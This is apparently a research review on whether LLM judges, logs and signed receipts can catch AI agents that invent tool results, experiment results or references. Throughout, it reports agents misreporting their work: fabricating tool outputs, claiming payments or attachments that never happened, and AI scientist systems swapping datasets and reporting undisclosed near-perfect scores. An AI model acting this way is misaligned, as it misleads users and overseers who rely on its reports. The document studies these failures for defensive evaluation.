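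No tool ran in this test, so neither version included a log. Five language models each received a request and a list of 8 to 19 hypothetical tools, and wrote the calls they would make. The judge saw the request, the tool descriptions and the planned calls. In the "ground truth" version it also saw a reference plan, which counts here as a reference answer. The judges' instructions were to ignore argument values and assess only the choice of tools, the argument names, the order of the calls and whether the plan covered the request. A judge following these instructions would have no reason to object to an invented value in either version.

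The agreement figures are also hard to interpret as detection rates. The program gives each plan four scores between 0 and 1, and the judge gives four of its own, choosing from 0, 0.5 and 1. Agreement on a score is

$$1 - |\,p - \ell\,|,$$

where $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's. The instructions tell the judge to start from 1 and deduct only for a clear violation. A judge that gave every plan full marks would therefore have an average agreement equal to the plans' average score.

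On hard items, that average is about 75% across the five models that wrote plans, while the judges without a reference reached about 79%. For Llama-3.3-70B's plans, giving everything full marks would yield 84.5%, and the judges averaged 84.3%. Much of the apparent ceiling therefore reflects the quality of the plans and the instruction to start from full marks. Agreement on hard items ranges from 69% to 85% depending on which model wrote the plans, but the six judges are always within about four points of one another on the same model's plans.

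The reference plan reduced agreement most on the order of calls, where Gemini's average fell from 80% to 64%. In one example, a user asked whether a cloud bill would exceed the budget. Without a reference, Gemini flagged that the first planned call needed a predicted trend that no earlier step had calculated. With the reference, it gave the order full marks, with the explanation that the two tools were independent. But the effect depends on difficulty. On hard items, GPT-5.4's agreement rose by about one point with the reference.

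Verma and colleagues also gave judges a reference plan from a different task. On hard plans by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. They interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the judge follows whatever reference it receives. But a judge that compared the plans with one for another task would have marked almost every tool as wrong, and its agreement would have fallen sharply. Gemini may have graded differently because it had a reference, without using the reference's contents. The paper also gives two different values for agreement with the right reference, 78.9% and 82.2%, so small differences deserve little weight.

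The program accepts only one order, even when two calls don't depend on each other. In one case a model swapped two independent calls, and the program scored the order 0.33, while the judge reasonably scored it 1. On 120 hard items, a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, but each item had only one annotator.

These results don't conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues. Both teams found that a reference can hurt when several answers are acceptable, and *AgentJudgeBench* did not test what a judge gains from a source or a log.

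### Judges with and without an agent's records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) varied the judge's access to an agent's records. The agents looked up patient data and wrote medical orders in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as a tenfold dose, a skipped laboratory check or an order that the agent reported but never placed. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately.

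The table gives the share of faulty copies the judges flagged minus the share of matching originals they flagged. A score of 0 means they couldn't tell the two apart, and 1 is a perfect score. In all four rows, the judge was instructed to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Error leaves the answer unchanged | Error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
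| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first −0.01 was unavoidable, because the judge received the same text for the original and the copy. The 0.00 beside it is more informative, because the answers differed in those cases and more than half of them contained a value that contradicted what the tool had returned. Without the returned data, the judges flagged about half of everything, and they flagged false values no more often than true ones.

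Seeing the tool calls helped judges much more with errors that left the answer unchanged. A list of calls shows whether the agent placed an order or skipped a laboratory check. Judges needed the returned data to catch a misreported laboratory result. With that data, they also stopped flagging most of the correct runs.

Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at catching misreported values, reducing the difference between faulty copies and originals by 0.18 for these errors. The reasoning apparently made some false values more convincing even when the judge could see the true ones.

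## Detecting invented research results and references

A research paper reports experiments that its readers did not see. Reviewers rarely repeat them, and a judge that receives only the paper can't. Authors write papers to persuade, so they choose which results to show and explain why those results support the conclusion. An accuracy of 79.8% in a table could come from a real experiment or from an author who ran nothing. An invented result has more chances to contradict itself in a long paper, but authors can also mislead with real numbers by leaving out how they got them.

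The same paper's reference list is much easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists.

### An audit of two AI scientists

AI scientist systems are agents that choose a research idea, write and run the code for it, and produce a paper. Several of their papers have passed peer review, with varying amounts of human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and then tested whether an LLM could find faults in the systems' work.

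The researchers made up a new task because a system might do well on a familiar one by remembering published answers. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then report the method's accuracy on a separate test set.

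Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection** means choosing datasets on which a high score is easy. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.
- **Data leakage** means letting the test data influence training. Neither system did this.
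- **Metric misuse** means reporting whichever measure looks best. The researchers found no sign of this either, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.
- **Post-hoc selection** means running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. Both systems leaned towards this. In one trial, the researchers reversed the test scores of five finished experiments and left the training and validation scores alone. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, having never chosen it before.

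The search for leakage also found something closer to fabrication. The researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had often replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated, and some of its papers did not disclose this. A paper that presents such a score as a result on the supplied benchmark misreports where the score came from, even though a program did print that number.

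For each fault, Gemini 2.5 Flash audited 200 projects, 100 with the fault and 100 without it. It received the task description, a list of warning signs and the paper, with or without the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone → with logs and code | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
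| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

With equal numbers of faulty and sound projects, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, so the auditor was at chance when it had only the project's paper. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 when it also had the logs and code. The study reports p-values below $10^{-7}$ for all four faults, but the published accuracies imply a much weaker value of about 0.002 for benchmark selection, which is still good evidence of a difference.

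Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the test. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers added these faults by hand. To create a leak, they edited the code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they didn't change it, it contained no trace of the leak for the auditor to find. A deliberate leak may also be easier to spot in the code than an accidental one.

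### Undisclosed choices and invented results

The four faults are mostly undisclosed choices. The experiments ran and the numbers are real, but the paper doesn't mention that the system picked an easy dataset or discarded several worse runs. The audit is therefore good evidence that one LLM could not recover omitted facts from a paper, but weaker evidence about invented results.

With the logs, an auditor might catch an invented result more easily than these faults, because it would only have to notice that no run produced the number. Deciding that a choice of dataset was inappropriate requires an opinion about research practice. Carelessly invented figures might also be easier to catch from the paper alone. So neither 51% nor 74% estimates how often an LLM would catch invented data. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), three LLM reviewers were asked only to detect fabrication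 in a set of 50 real papers and 50 with fabricated results. They were right 45% to 57% of the time.

Even with the full logs and code, the auditor in the study by Luo and colleagues missed 22% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 5% of submitted papers had one of these faults, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

The false-alarm rate was highest for benchmark selection, at 42%. One warning sign was that the system had ignored harder datasets without justification. A system that picks four datasets out of 20 will nearly always have ignored some harder ones, so this sign appears in most sound projects too. The log shows which datasets the system chose, but not whether the choice was reasonable.

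The detection rate was lowest for post-hoc selection, at 67%. To catch this fault, the auditor has to compare the paper with every run in the log and notice which ones are missing from the paper. The published prompt for this fault ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake. If the experiment used the same wording, the auditor may have answered some cases incorrectly because of it.

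### Invented references in published papers

A reference usually gives a title, authors, a year and a place of publication, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page. A judge can search for all of this in public indexes, which would not contain a test that someone ran on a laptop.

Invented references still get through peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Most of these papers had only a few invented references, mixed in with correct ones. Reviewers who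 work in a different specialty are unlikely to notice that one unfamiliar title among fifty doesn't exist.

Journals also publish papers with invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports on a large audit of biomedical papers, which found at least one invented reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The same Columbia University team then checked 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, where the rate rose from one in 1,600 to one in 435 over the same period, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers by the time of the audit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a journal article that researchers at a Korean state institute withdrew shortly after publication because an AI had made up eleven of its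 references.

The true numbers are probably higher. The Columbia team's second audit covered only references with a DOI, so it could not find invented ones that lacked one. A third audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several other works cite it, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another could pass. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the third audit still estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025.

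GPTZero's checker also misses some faulty references. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave it 467 from real manuscripts, and it flagged 338 (72%). Some of the 467 cite real works with wrong details, so the checker may do better on references to works that don't exist.

### Checking references with and without a search

A language model can judge a reference from memory because its training data includes a lot of scientific literature. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a web search improves these judgments. They started with 982 real physics references and left about a third unchanged. GPT-4o-mini altered details such as the year or an author's name in another third, and rewrote the rest into plausible references to works that don't exist. Three models then sorted 792 of these references into the three groups, first without and then with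 a web search. The table gives the F1 score for each group.

| Judge | Invented works, no search → search | Real works with altered details | Correct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.798 → 0.839 | 0.521 → 0.618 | 0.561 → 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.821 → 0.916 | 0.582 → 0.743 | 0.657 → 0.775 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.639 → 0.900 | 0.458 → 0.701 | 0.556 → 0.750 |

The search helped every model with every group. Gemini gained the most, and with a search it did better on invented works than either other model did without one. Khajavi and colleagues also built a system that looks up each reference in several scholarly indexes and has a language model compare it with the closest match. The system scored 0.983 on invented works.

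Two of the models were quite good at recognising invented works even without a search. Most of the original papers were on a public preprint server, and half were from 2020 or earlier, so the models may have seen many of them in training and used that memory as a partial substitute for the source. The judges may also have recognised the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the invented references.

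Memory is much less useful for recent papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) had models check references without a search and found that most models treated unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from an older set, mostly published between 2021 and 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Two Anthropic models with later training data flagged only 7% and 12% of the newer papers. These two models may have seen the newer papers in training, so Kim and colleagues could not fully separate good judgement from memory.

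### When a lookup finds nothing

A lookup can prove that a work exists, but not that it was invented. In the same benchmark, when GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five queries to three databases for each reference, the share of invented references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of real references on its own and 43% with access to a checking program written by the researchers.

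These models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details conflict with an existing record. A person should check the rest.

They also tried a different order, in which their program checked every reference first and a language model checked only those the program couldn't settle. This caught 97% to 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. They treat these figures as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

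Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references and 20 are faulty, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. GPT-5.1 with lookups would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 470 others. The two-stage check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch all or nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 36 others.

Completely invented works are far rarer than that. The biomedical audit found 4,046 among roughly 97 million references, or about one in 24,000. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flagged 4% of real references would raise nearly a thousand false alarms for each invented work.

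A more cautious lookup can avoid most of these false alarms. In the Columbia team's second audit, an automated tool flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references, and two experts confirmed 85.8% of a random sample of 400 flagged references. If the sample is representative, the tool wrongly flagged only about 160 references in the whole collection. Business News This Week doesn't report how many invented references the tool missed.

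### Real works that don't support the claim

A reference implies that a work exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. Looking up the title checks only whether the work exists. *False citing* describes a retracted study of China's space industry that cited a Chinese government policy document on eye health. The document may well be real, but it is hard to see what it could have supported. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted another paper partly because many of its references were irrelevant or incorrectly cited.

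This kind of error is common even when a model is given the right documents. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) gave two small Llama models up to 15 documents each and had them write reports with a citation after each statement. The cited document did not support the statement in 93 of the smaller model's 301 citations (31%) and 107 of the larger model's 572 (19%). Newer and larger models may do better.

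An LLM judge that could read the cited documents decided which citations were wrong. On a sample of 100, its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human assessors (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some of the statements with wrong citations may have been true. In one example from Dassen and colleagues, a model generates a correct statement but cites a document that conflicts with it. A judge that checks only whether the statement is true and the document exists would pass this citation. To catch the error, the judge has to read the document, just as a judge of summaries has to read the article being summarized.

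Judges without documents do poorly at this task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on matching citations to the right works, in which an LLM judge without retrieval had a recall of only 16–17%. Reading the full text also takes more work than looking up a title, and much of the scientific literature is behind paywalls. A conference that screens submissions automatically will therefore find it much easier to remove references to works that don't exist than references that misrepresent real works.

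## Detecting tool results that no tool returned

A blind judge that reads "It is 31 °C and sunny in Mumbai" has to decide whether a weather service returned that reading. Ghafouri's clinical experiment tested this ability directly and found that judges given only the task and the final answer flagged misreported values no more often than true ones. Most other studies of invented tool results count how often agents produce them, or test judges that can also read the agent's calls. Gurram's study of simulated tools, which compares ways of grading agents, comes closest to a second direct measurement. It doesn't report a detection rate for blind judges, but its published figures allow a rough estimate.

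### A program that recomputes the tool result

Gurram gave 13 language models tasks that required a calendar, a weather service, medical records or a shop. The tools were simulated, and all except the calendar always returned the same output for the same arguments. Anyone with the code can therefore recompute those outputs, such as Mumbai's simulated temperature, after a run has ended. Gurram used this to build a validator that grades runs without a language model or human labels.

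The validator works out from the user's request which calls the task needs and what they should return. A run passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent executed every required call.
2. The calls had the right arguments when they ran.
3. The run made the right changes to stored data, if the task asked for any.
4. The answer contains every value it should, and each value follows from the correct tool result or the request.

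This works only if the simulator returns the same output when a call is repeated. Gurram replayed the 10,396 successful calls to repeatable tools in the logs, and the outputs matched every time. However, the lists of correct calls in the task files contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the program that generated a task picked a product or date at random for the request and then picked again for the list. Gurram therefore derived the correct calls from the requests. The agents' average accuracy was 46.8% by this measure and would have been 27.5% with the stored lists.

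Gurram regraded 33,583 runs in total. For the 12,673 runs by open-weight models, only the final answer and the number of steps remained, so the validator could check only the fourth condition.

### Answers written before the tool could run

Gurram also counted how often agents reported a result without receiving any tool output. The table covers nine of the 13 models. One column of fabrication rates comes from a fixed rule, and the other from GPT-4.1-mini, which labelled the runs with no tool call.

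| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Fabricated, by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
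| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule rarely flags a run that GPT-4.1-mini would clear, but it misses about a third of those that GPT-4.1-mini flags. Its range of 0% to 42.5% is therefore a lower bound. No human has checked GPT-4.1-mini's labels yet.

The harness made these fabrications much more common because it accepted a final answer in the same response as a tool call and never made the call. It did not make the model stop and wait for the result.

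These rates therefore describe models in this particular harness. Gurram suggests much of the fabrication would disappear if the harness stopped the model after each action, or rejected a final answer that follows an unexecuted action. Bolin describes a loop for Codex CLI in which each response is either a message or a tool call request, which should rule out this failure.

The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the fabrications. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as a web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference within the margin Gurram had set in advance.

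Evidence from agents on longer, open-ended work is more anecdotal. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours in AI Digest's AI Village, a community of agents that each have their own computer. AI Digest's staff never noticed a model state in its reasoning that it intended to lie, and then lie. They did see many self-serving falsehoods that the models should have been able to avoid. A judge that looks for stated intent would miss these falsehoods.

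### What graders without the tool results missed

Earlier versions of Gurram's study used two other graders, which compared each answer with a stored reference but did not have the tool results. The first was text matching, which accepted an answer if it contained one of the reference's first few longer words. The references describe the task instead of giving its answer, so when the reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", any answer that mentioned Mumbai passed. The second was a panel of three language models that decided by majority vote.

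| Model | Correct, by the validator | Correct, by text matching | Correct, by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

The gap was largest for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which scored 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% by the validator on the same 306 runs. It executed no tool in 94% of these runs, and the validator labelled 51% of them as fabricated. The invented answers named the right city or event, which is all that text matching requires. The panel was stricter but still ranked Gemini-2.0-Flash above GPT-4.1-nano, which fabricated nothing in these runs and was correct about ten times as often.

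The panel also missed most of the effect of a wrong argument. When Gurram changed one argument before a call ran, the error rate measured by the validator rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points. The panel estimated an increase of 2.5 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Text matching scored the agents 3.2 points higher after the change, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference.

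The panel's estimate was small mainly because the panel had already rejected 67.2% of the answers in the unaltered runs, which left few verdicts that could change from right to wrong. Of the 286 answers that the change turned from right to wrong, the validator labelled only 27 as fabricated. The comparison therefore shows how much graders miss without tool results, but it doesn't measure how often they catch invented results.

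Other figures from the same experiment are closer to a detection rate. In 351 of the pairs, neither run executed a tool, so no answer could be correct by the validator's standard. The panel rejected 60.7% of these answers in the unaltered runs. Some of the runs may have ended without claiming a result, which is easier for a judge to reject, so the detection rate for fabrications could be lower.

Another 376 pairs, in which the altered call ran without an error message, give a lower bound on the panel's false-alarm rate. The validator accepted 277 of the matching unaltered runs, and the panel rejected about 301 of the 376 unaltered answers. Even if those rejections included all 99 answers the validator did not accept, the panel must have rejected at least 202 of the 277 correct answers, or 73%. It rejected correct answers more often than answers with no tool call behind them, and its balanced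 accuracy was at most 0.44. The same calculation gives at most 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini as the only judge.

This estimate is crude because the two groups of runs contain different mixes of models and tasks. The panel also had an unhelpful reference. A judge told to compare "31 °C and sunny" with "Weather analysis for Mumbai" may reject the answer because the reference contains no temperature, whether or not the reading is real. A better prompt might lower the false-alarm rate, but it wouldn't show the judge which temperatures came from the tool.

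### Why three annotators agreed on wrong verdicts

Three people also judged whether 100 of the runs with an altered argument were correct. They were unanimous on 91, and their Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.877. Agreement this high would normally be a good reason to trust the labels.

The validator could grade 85 of these runs, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. Gurram compared the disputed answers with the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two cases were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In another four, the agent had correctly declined to do something, such as book an occupied slot, and the annotators marked it wrong because the reference was based on the booking having gone through.

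The annotators had the same descriptive references as the LLM panel. If three people read "31 °C and sunny" beside "Weather analysis for Mumbai", all three will probably accept it. Their agreement shows that they read the text the same way, but not whether a weather service returned that result. Like the LLM panel's errors, theirs weren't independent, because all three lacked the same evidence.

Developers often test an LLM judge by its agreement with human labels. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. A judge could score higher on this test by accepting the same invented results the annotators accepted.

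The current version of Gurram's study withdraws several claims from its first two versions, which relied on text matching and LLM judges. One was that a wrong argument had about a 0.62 probability of affecting the answer. The score behind that figure had mostly picked out runs in which the altered value never reached a tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash had also appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments, but it had seldom made a call that an argument could affect. A third claim concerned a program that withholds suspicious answers, which had reduced errors mainly by withholding many answers and did no better than withholding the same number at random.

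The study still has limits. Gurram is its only author and developed the validator while looking at some of the data it would grade, and a single person settled the 18 disagreements. The harness didn't give the models a list of the arguments each tool takes. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. All 13 models are well behind the current generation, so the fabrication rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The models' age matters less for the comparison between graders, because every grader scored the same runs.

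### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

Annotators who can read the whole run are in a better position to judge it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four widely used tool-calling benchmarks, with access to every call, tool output and change to stored data. They disagreed with the benchmark's own verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). The disagreement rate was lowest (9.8%) for τ²-Bench, which mainly uses programs to check the final database, and highest (30.5%) for LiveMCPBench, where a language model grades the run.

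Vaghasiya and colleagues name answer-only scoring as one cause of these disagreements but don't count it separately. In many of the other errors, a grader rejected work that the experts accepted, as in eight of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench. The 18.5% is therefore the combined error rate of several kinds of grader, not the share of fabrications that a blind judge misses.

Checks on stored data can also pass an agent that did nothing. In one τ²-Bench case, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without starting either return. The benchmark expected an unchanged database and had no separate check for the returns, so the agent passed.

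LiveMCPBench's language model writes new grading criteria every time it runs. The same agent's score on the same 95 tasks ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 repetitions. The agent's behaviour also varied between repetitions, so the judge accounts for only part of that spread.

Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a benchmark in which programs check the outcome first and a language model can't overrule a failed check. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it rejected work that the experts accepted. They tested it on their own tasks, which may suit this method better than most.

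### Calls that ran but returned nothing usable

An agent can also invent a result after a real tool call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values, such as a bank balance, in fictional company systems where the tool always returned something useless. The model answered dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 runs. In all but one of these, it presented a value that the tool's output did not support, and in the remaining one it gave a false reason for declining.

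| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "OK", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% |

The model was honest whenever the tool reported an error, and fabricated only when the tool reported success but the value was missing, which the model had to notice for itself.

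Sethi and colleagues count two kinds of answer as fabrications, and their published rates combine the two. A judge that cannot see the evidence could easily flag "The current balance is #Zx!!", in which the model copies the unreadable characters, but it would have no reason to flag "The current balance is $4,182.30", which reads like any other balance.

A short instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer prevented most of these fabrications, reducing the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the model wrote "FAILED", the answer was honest in at least 99.7% of cases. A judge with only the text can read this line too, but it helps only if the model reports the failure. If the model writes "OK" and invents a balance, the judge can't tell that the balance isn't real.

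*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on real files and databases, causing faults in 2,100 runs. The share of runs in which the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also varied widely by type of fault. It was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, the agent reported that it could not get the answer.

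In one of these runs, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750. The 32,000 came from real data, but the claim that it covered all rows was false. A blind judge cannot see that half the rows are missing, and the agent may not have noticed either. Agents that received partial or garbled data rarely repeated the call.

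*ToolFailBench* (2026) separates invented tool output from related faults, such as skipping a necessary tool or ignoring a tool's result. The best of the 19 models it tested used its tools without any of these faults in 86.33% of runs, and fabrication accounts for only some of the remaining runs.

### Judges that could read the calls

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents routine office tasks and had an LLM judge read each run, including the tool calls. Some agents claimed to have sent a message or completed a booking when the record contained no such action. One agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached. The judge pointed out that the email call had no attachment, and that the agent had noted two steps earlier that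 it would not be able to attach the file. A judge that saw only the text of the email would have found nothing wrong with it.

Baek and colleagues say that the judge could generally identify such claims, but they don't count the claims or report how many it missed. In a sample of runs, human reviewers agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria at one institute and 390 of 408 at the other. These criteria covered the agents' work as a whole, and few of them can have concerned a false claim.

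Another of their agents clicked a payment button while booking a flight and said it could see a message confirming the payment. It had not yet looked at the page after clicking. When it did, the page still showed the payment form. The agent later claimed to see the reservation details and added two flights to the user's real calendar. Anyone who then checked the calendar would have found entries that seemed to confirm the booking.

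Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found much worse results with judges that could read the record. The study used customer-service runs in which the agent had, for example, announced a refund that the database did not contain. Five judges read the full conversations, including the tool outputs, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The area under the ROC curve never exceeded 0.65, even when the judge also had a full specification of the task. In the condition Advani calls "blind", the judge still saw the whole run. Judges scored runs higher when the agent sounded confident, regardless of the outcome.

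The two studies used different models and tasks, but the questions they asked the judge probably also affected the results. Baek and colleagues broke each task into 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key. The judge could answer many of these by looking at a single call. Advani's judges had to give one verdict on a whole conversation, although a checklist of five criteria didn't raise their scores above 0.65 either.

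Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with an early version of a monitoring system. A language model that could read the agent's run rejected final answers it considered fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. They replaced this check with a program that searches the tool outputs for the main values in the answer, and used a model only to judge whether the agent had answered what the user asked. The new check, together with a model that supervised the agent's steps, reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

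Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the agents' closing messages. On tasks outside its training data, its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, well above that of the LLM judges given the full conversation. By the bound that Chakraborty and colleagues use, the total variation distance between the messages in false and genuine successes was at least 0.42, a considerable difference. But Advani identified false successes partly by phrases such as "has been processed" in those same messages, and genuine successes didn't need to contain them. Removing the 30 most predictive words hardly changed the classifier's score in an easier test, though related wording could still have revealed the label.

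## What logs and receipts add, and where they fall short

A log can expose an invented test run only if the agent can't write to the log. Coding agents can usually edit files, so a log in the project folder is only slightly better evidence than the agent's own report. In a receipt system, the software that runs the agent signs each log entry with a key that the agent never sees. The agent can still write a false report, but it can't produce a signed entry to support it.

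### How a receipt works

Basu's receipts use two standard tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. HMAC combines a hash with a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can compute the right string for a message. For each tool call, the runtime computes

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{identifier},\ \text{tool name},\ h(\text{input}),\ h(\text{output}),\ \text{time}\big),$$

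where $k$ is the secret key and $h$ is the hash function. For the agent that really ran the tests, the process goes like this:

1. The agent requests the test command.
2. The runtime executes the command, and the test program prints "212 passed".
3. The runtime hashes the command and the output, extracts the key facts (here, 212 passes), and stores them with an identifier, the time and the signature.
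4. The runtime gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt.
5. The model writes its report. It labels each claim as a tool result, an inference or another kind of claim, and adds the identifier of the receipt that supports it.
6. A program looks up the identifier, checks the signature and compares the claim with the stored facts.

An agent that ran nothing has no such receipt to cite. If it makes up an identifier, the lookup in step 6 fails. If an agent did run the tests but incorrectly reports 215 passes, the comparison fails.

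The test-suite example is harder to catch because the agent took the number 212 from a file listing, which has its own receipt, perhaps with a result count of 212. Basu describes checking the signature, the count and the extracted facts, but not comparing the tool's name. An agent that cited the listing as evidence of a test run could therefore pass unless the developer added that comparison.

How much a receipt can verify also depends on which facts the runtime extracts, because the receipt stores the command and output only as hashes. If the runtime doesn't extract the number of passing tests, the receipt shows that a command ran but not how many tests passed. Nobody can tell from a hash whether the agent tested the whole project or a single file, although someone who suspects a particular command can hash it and check for a match. Developers therefore still need the full log.

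A plain log would expose the same fabrications if the developer stored it where the agent couldn't change it. The signature matters when entries pass through software the developer doesn't trust, including the model.

### Why an agent's account of a call is not a receipt

Agents often paste a tool's output into their reports, but an agent can also generate text that looks like a log, such as "212 passed in 14.20s", without running anything.

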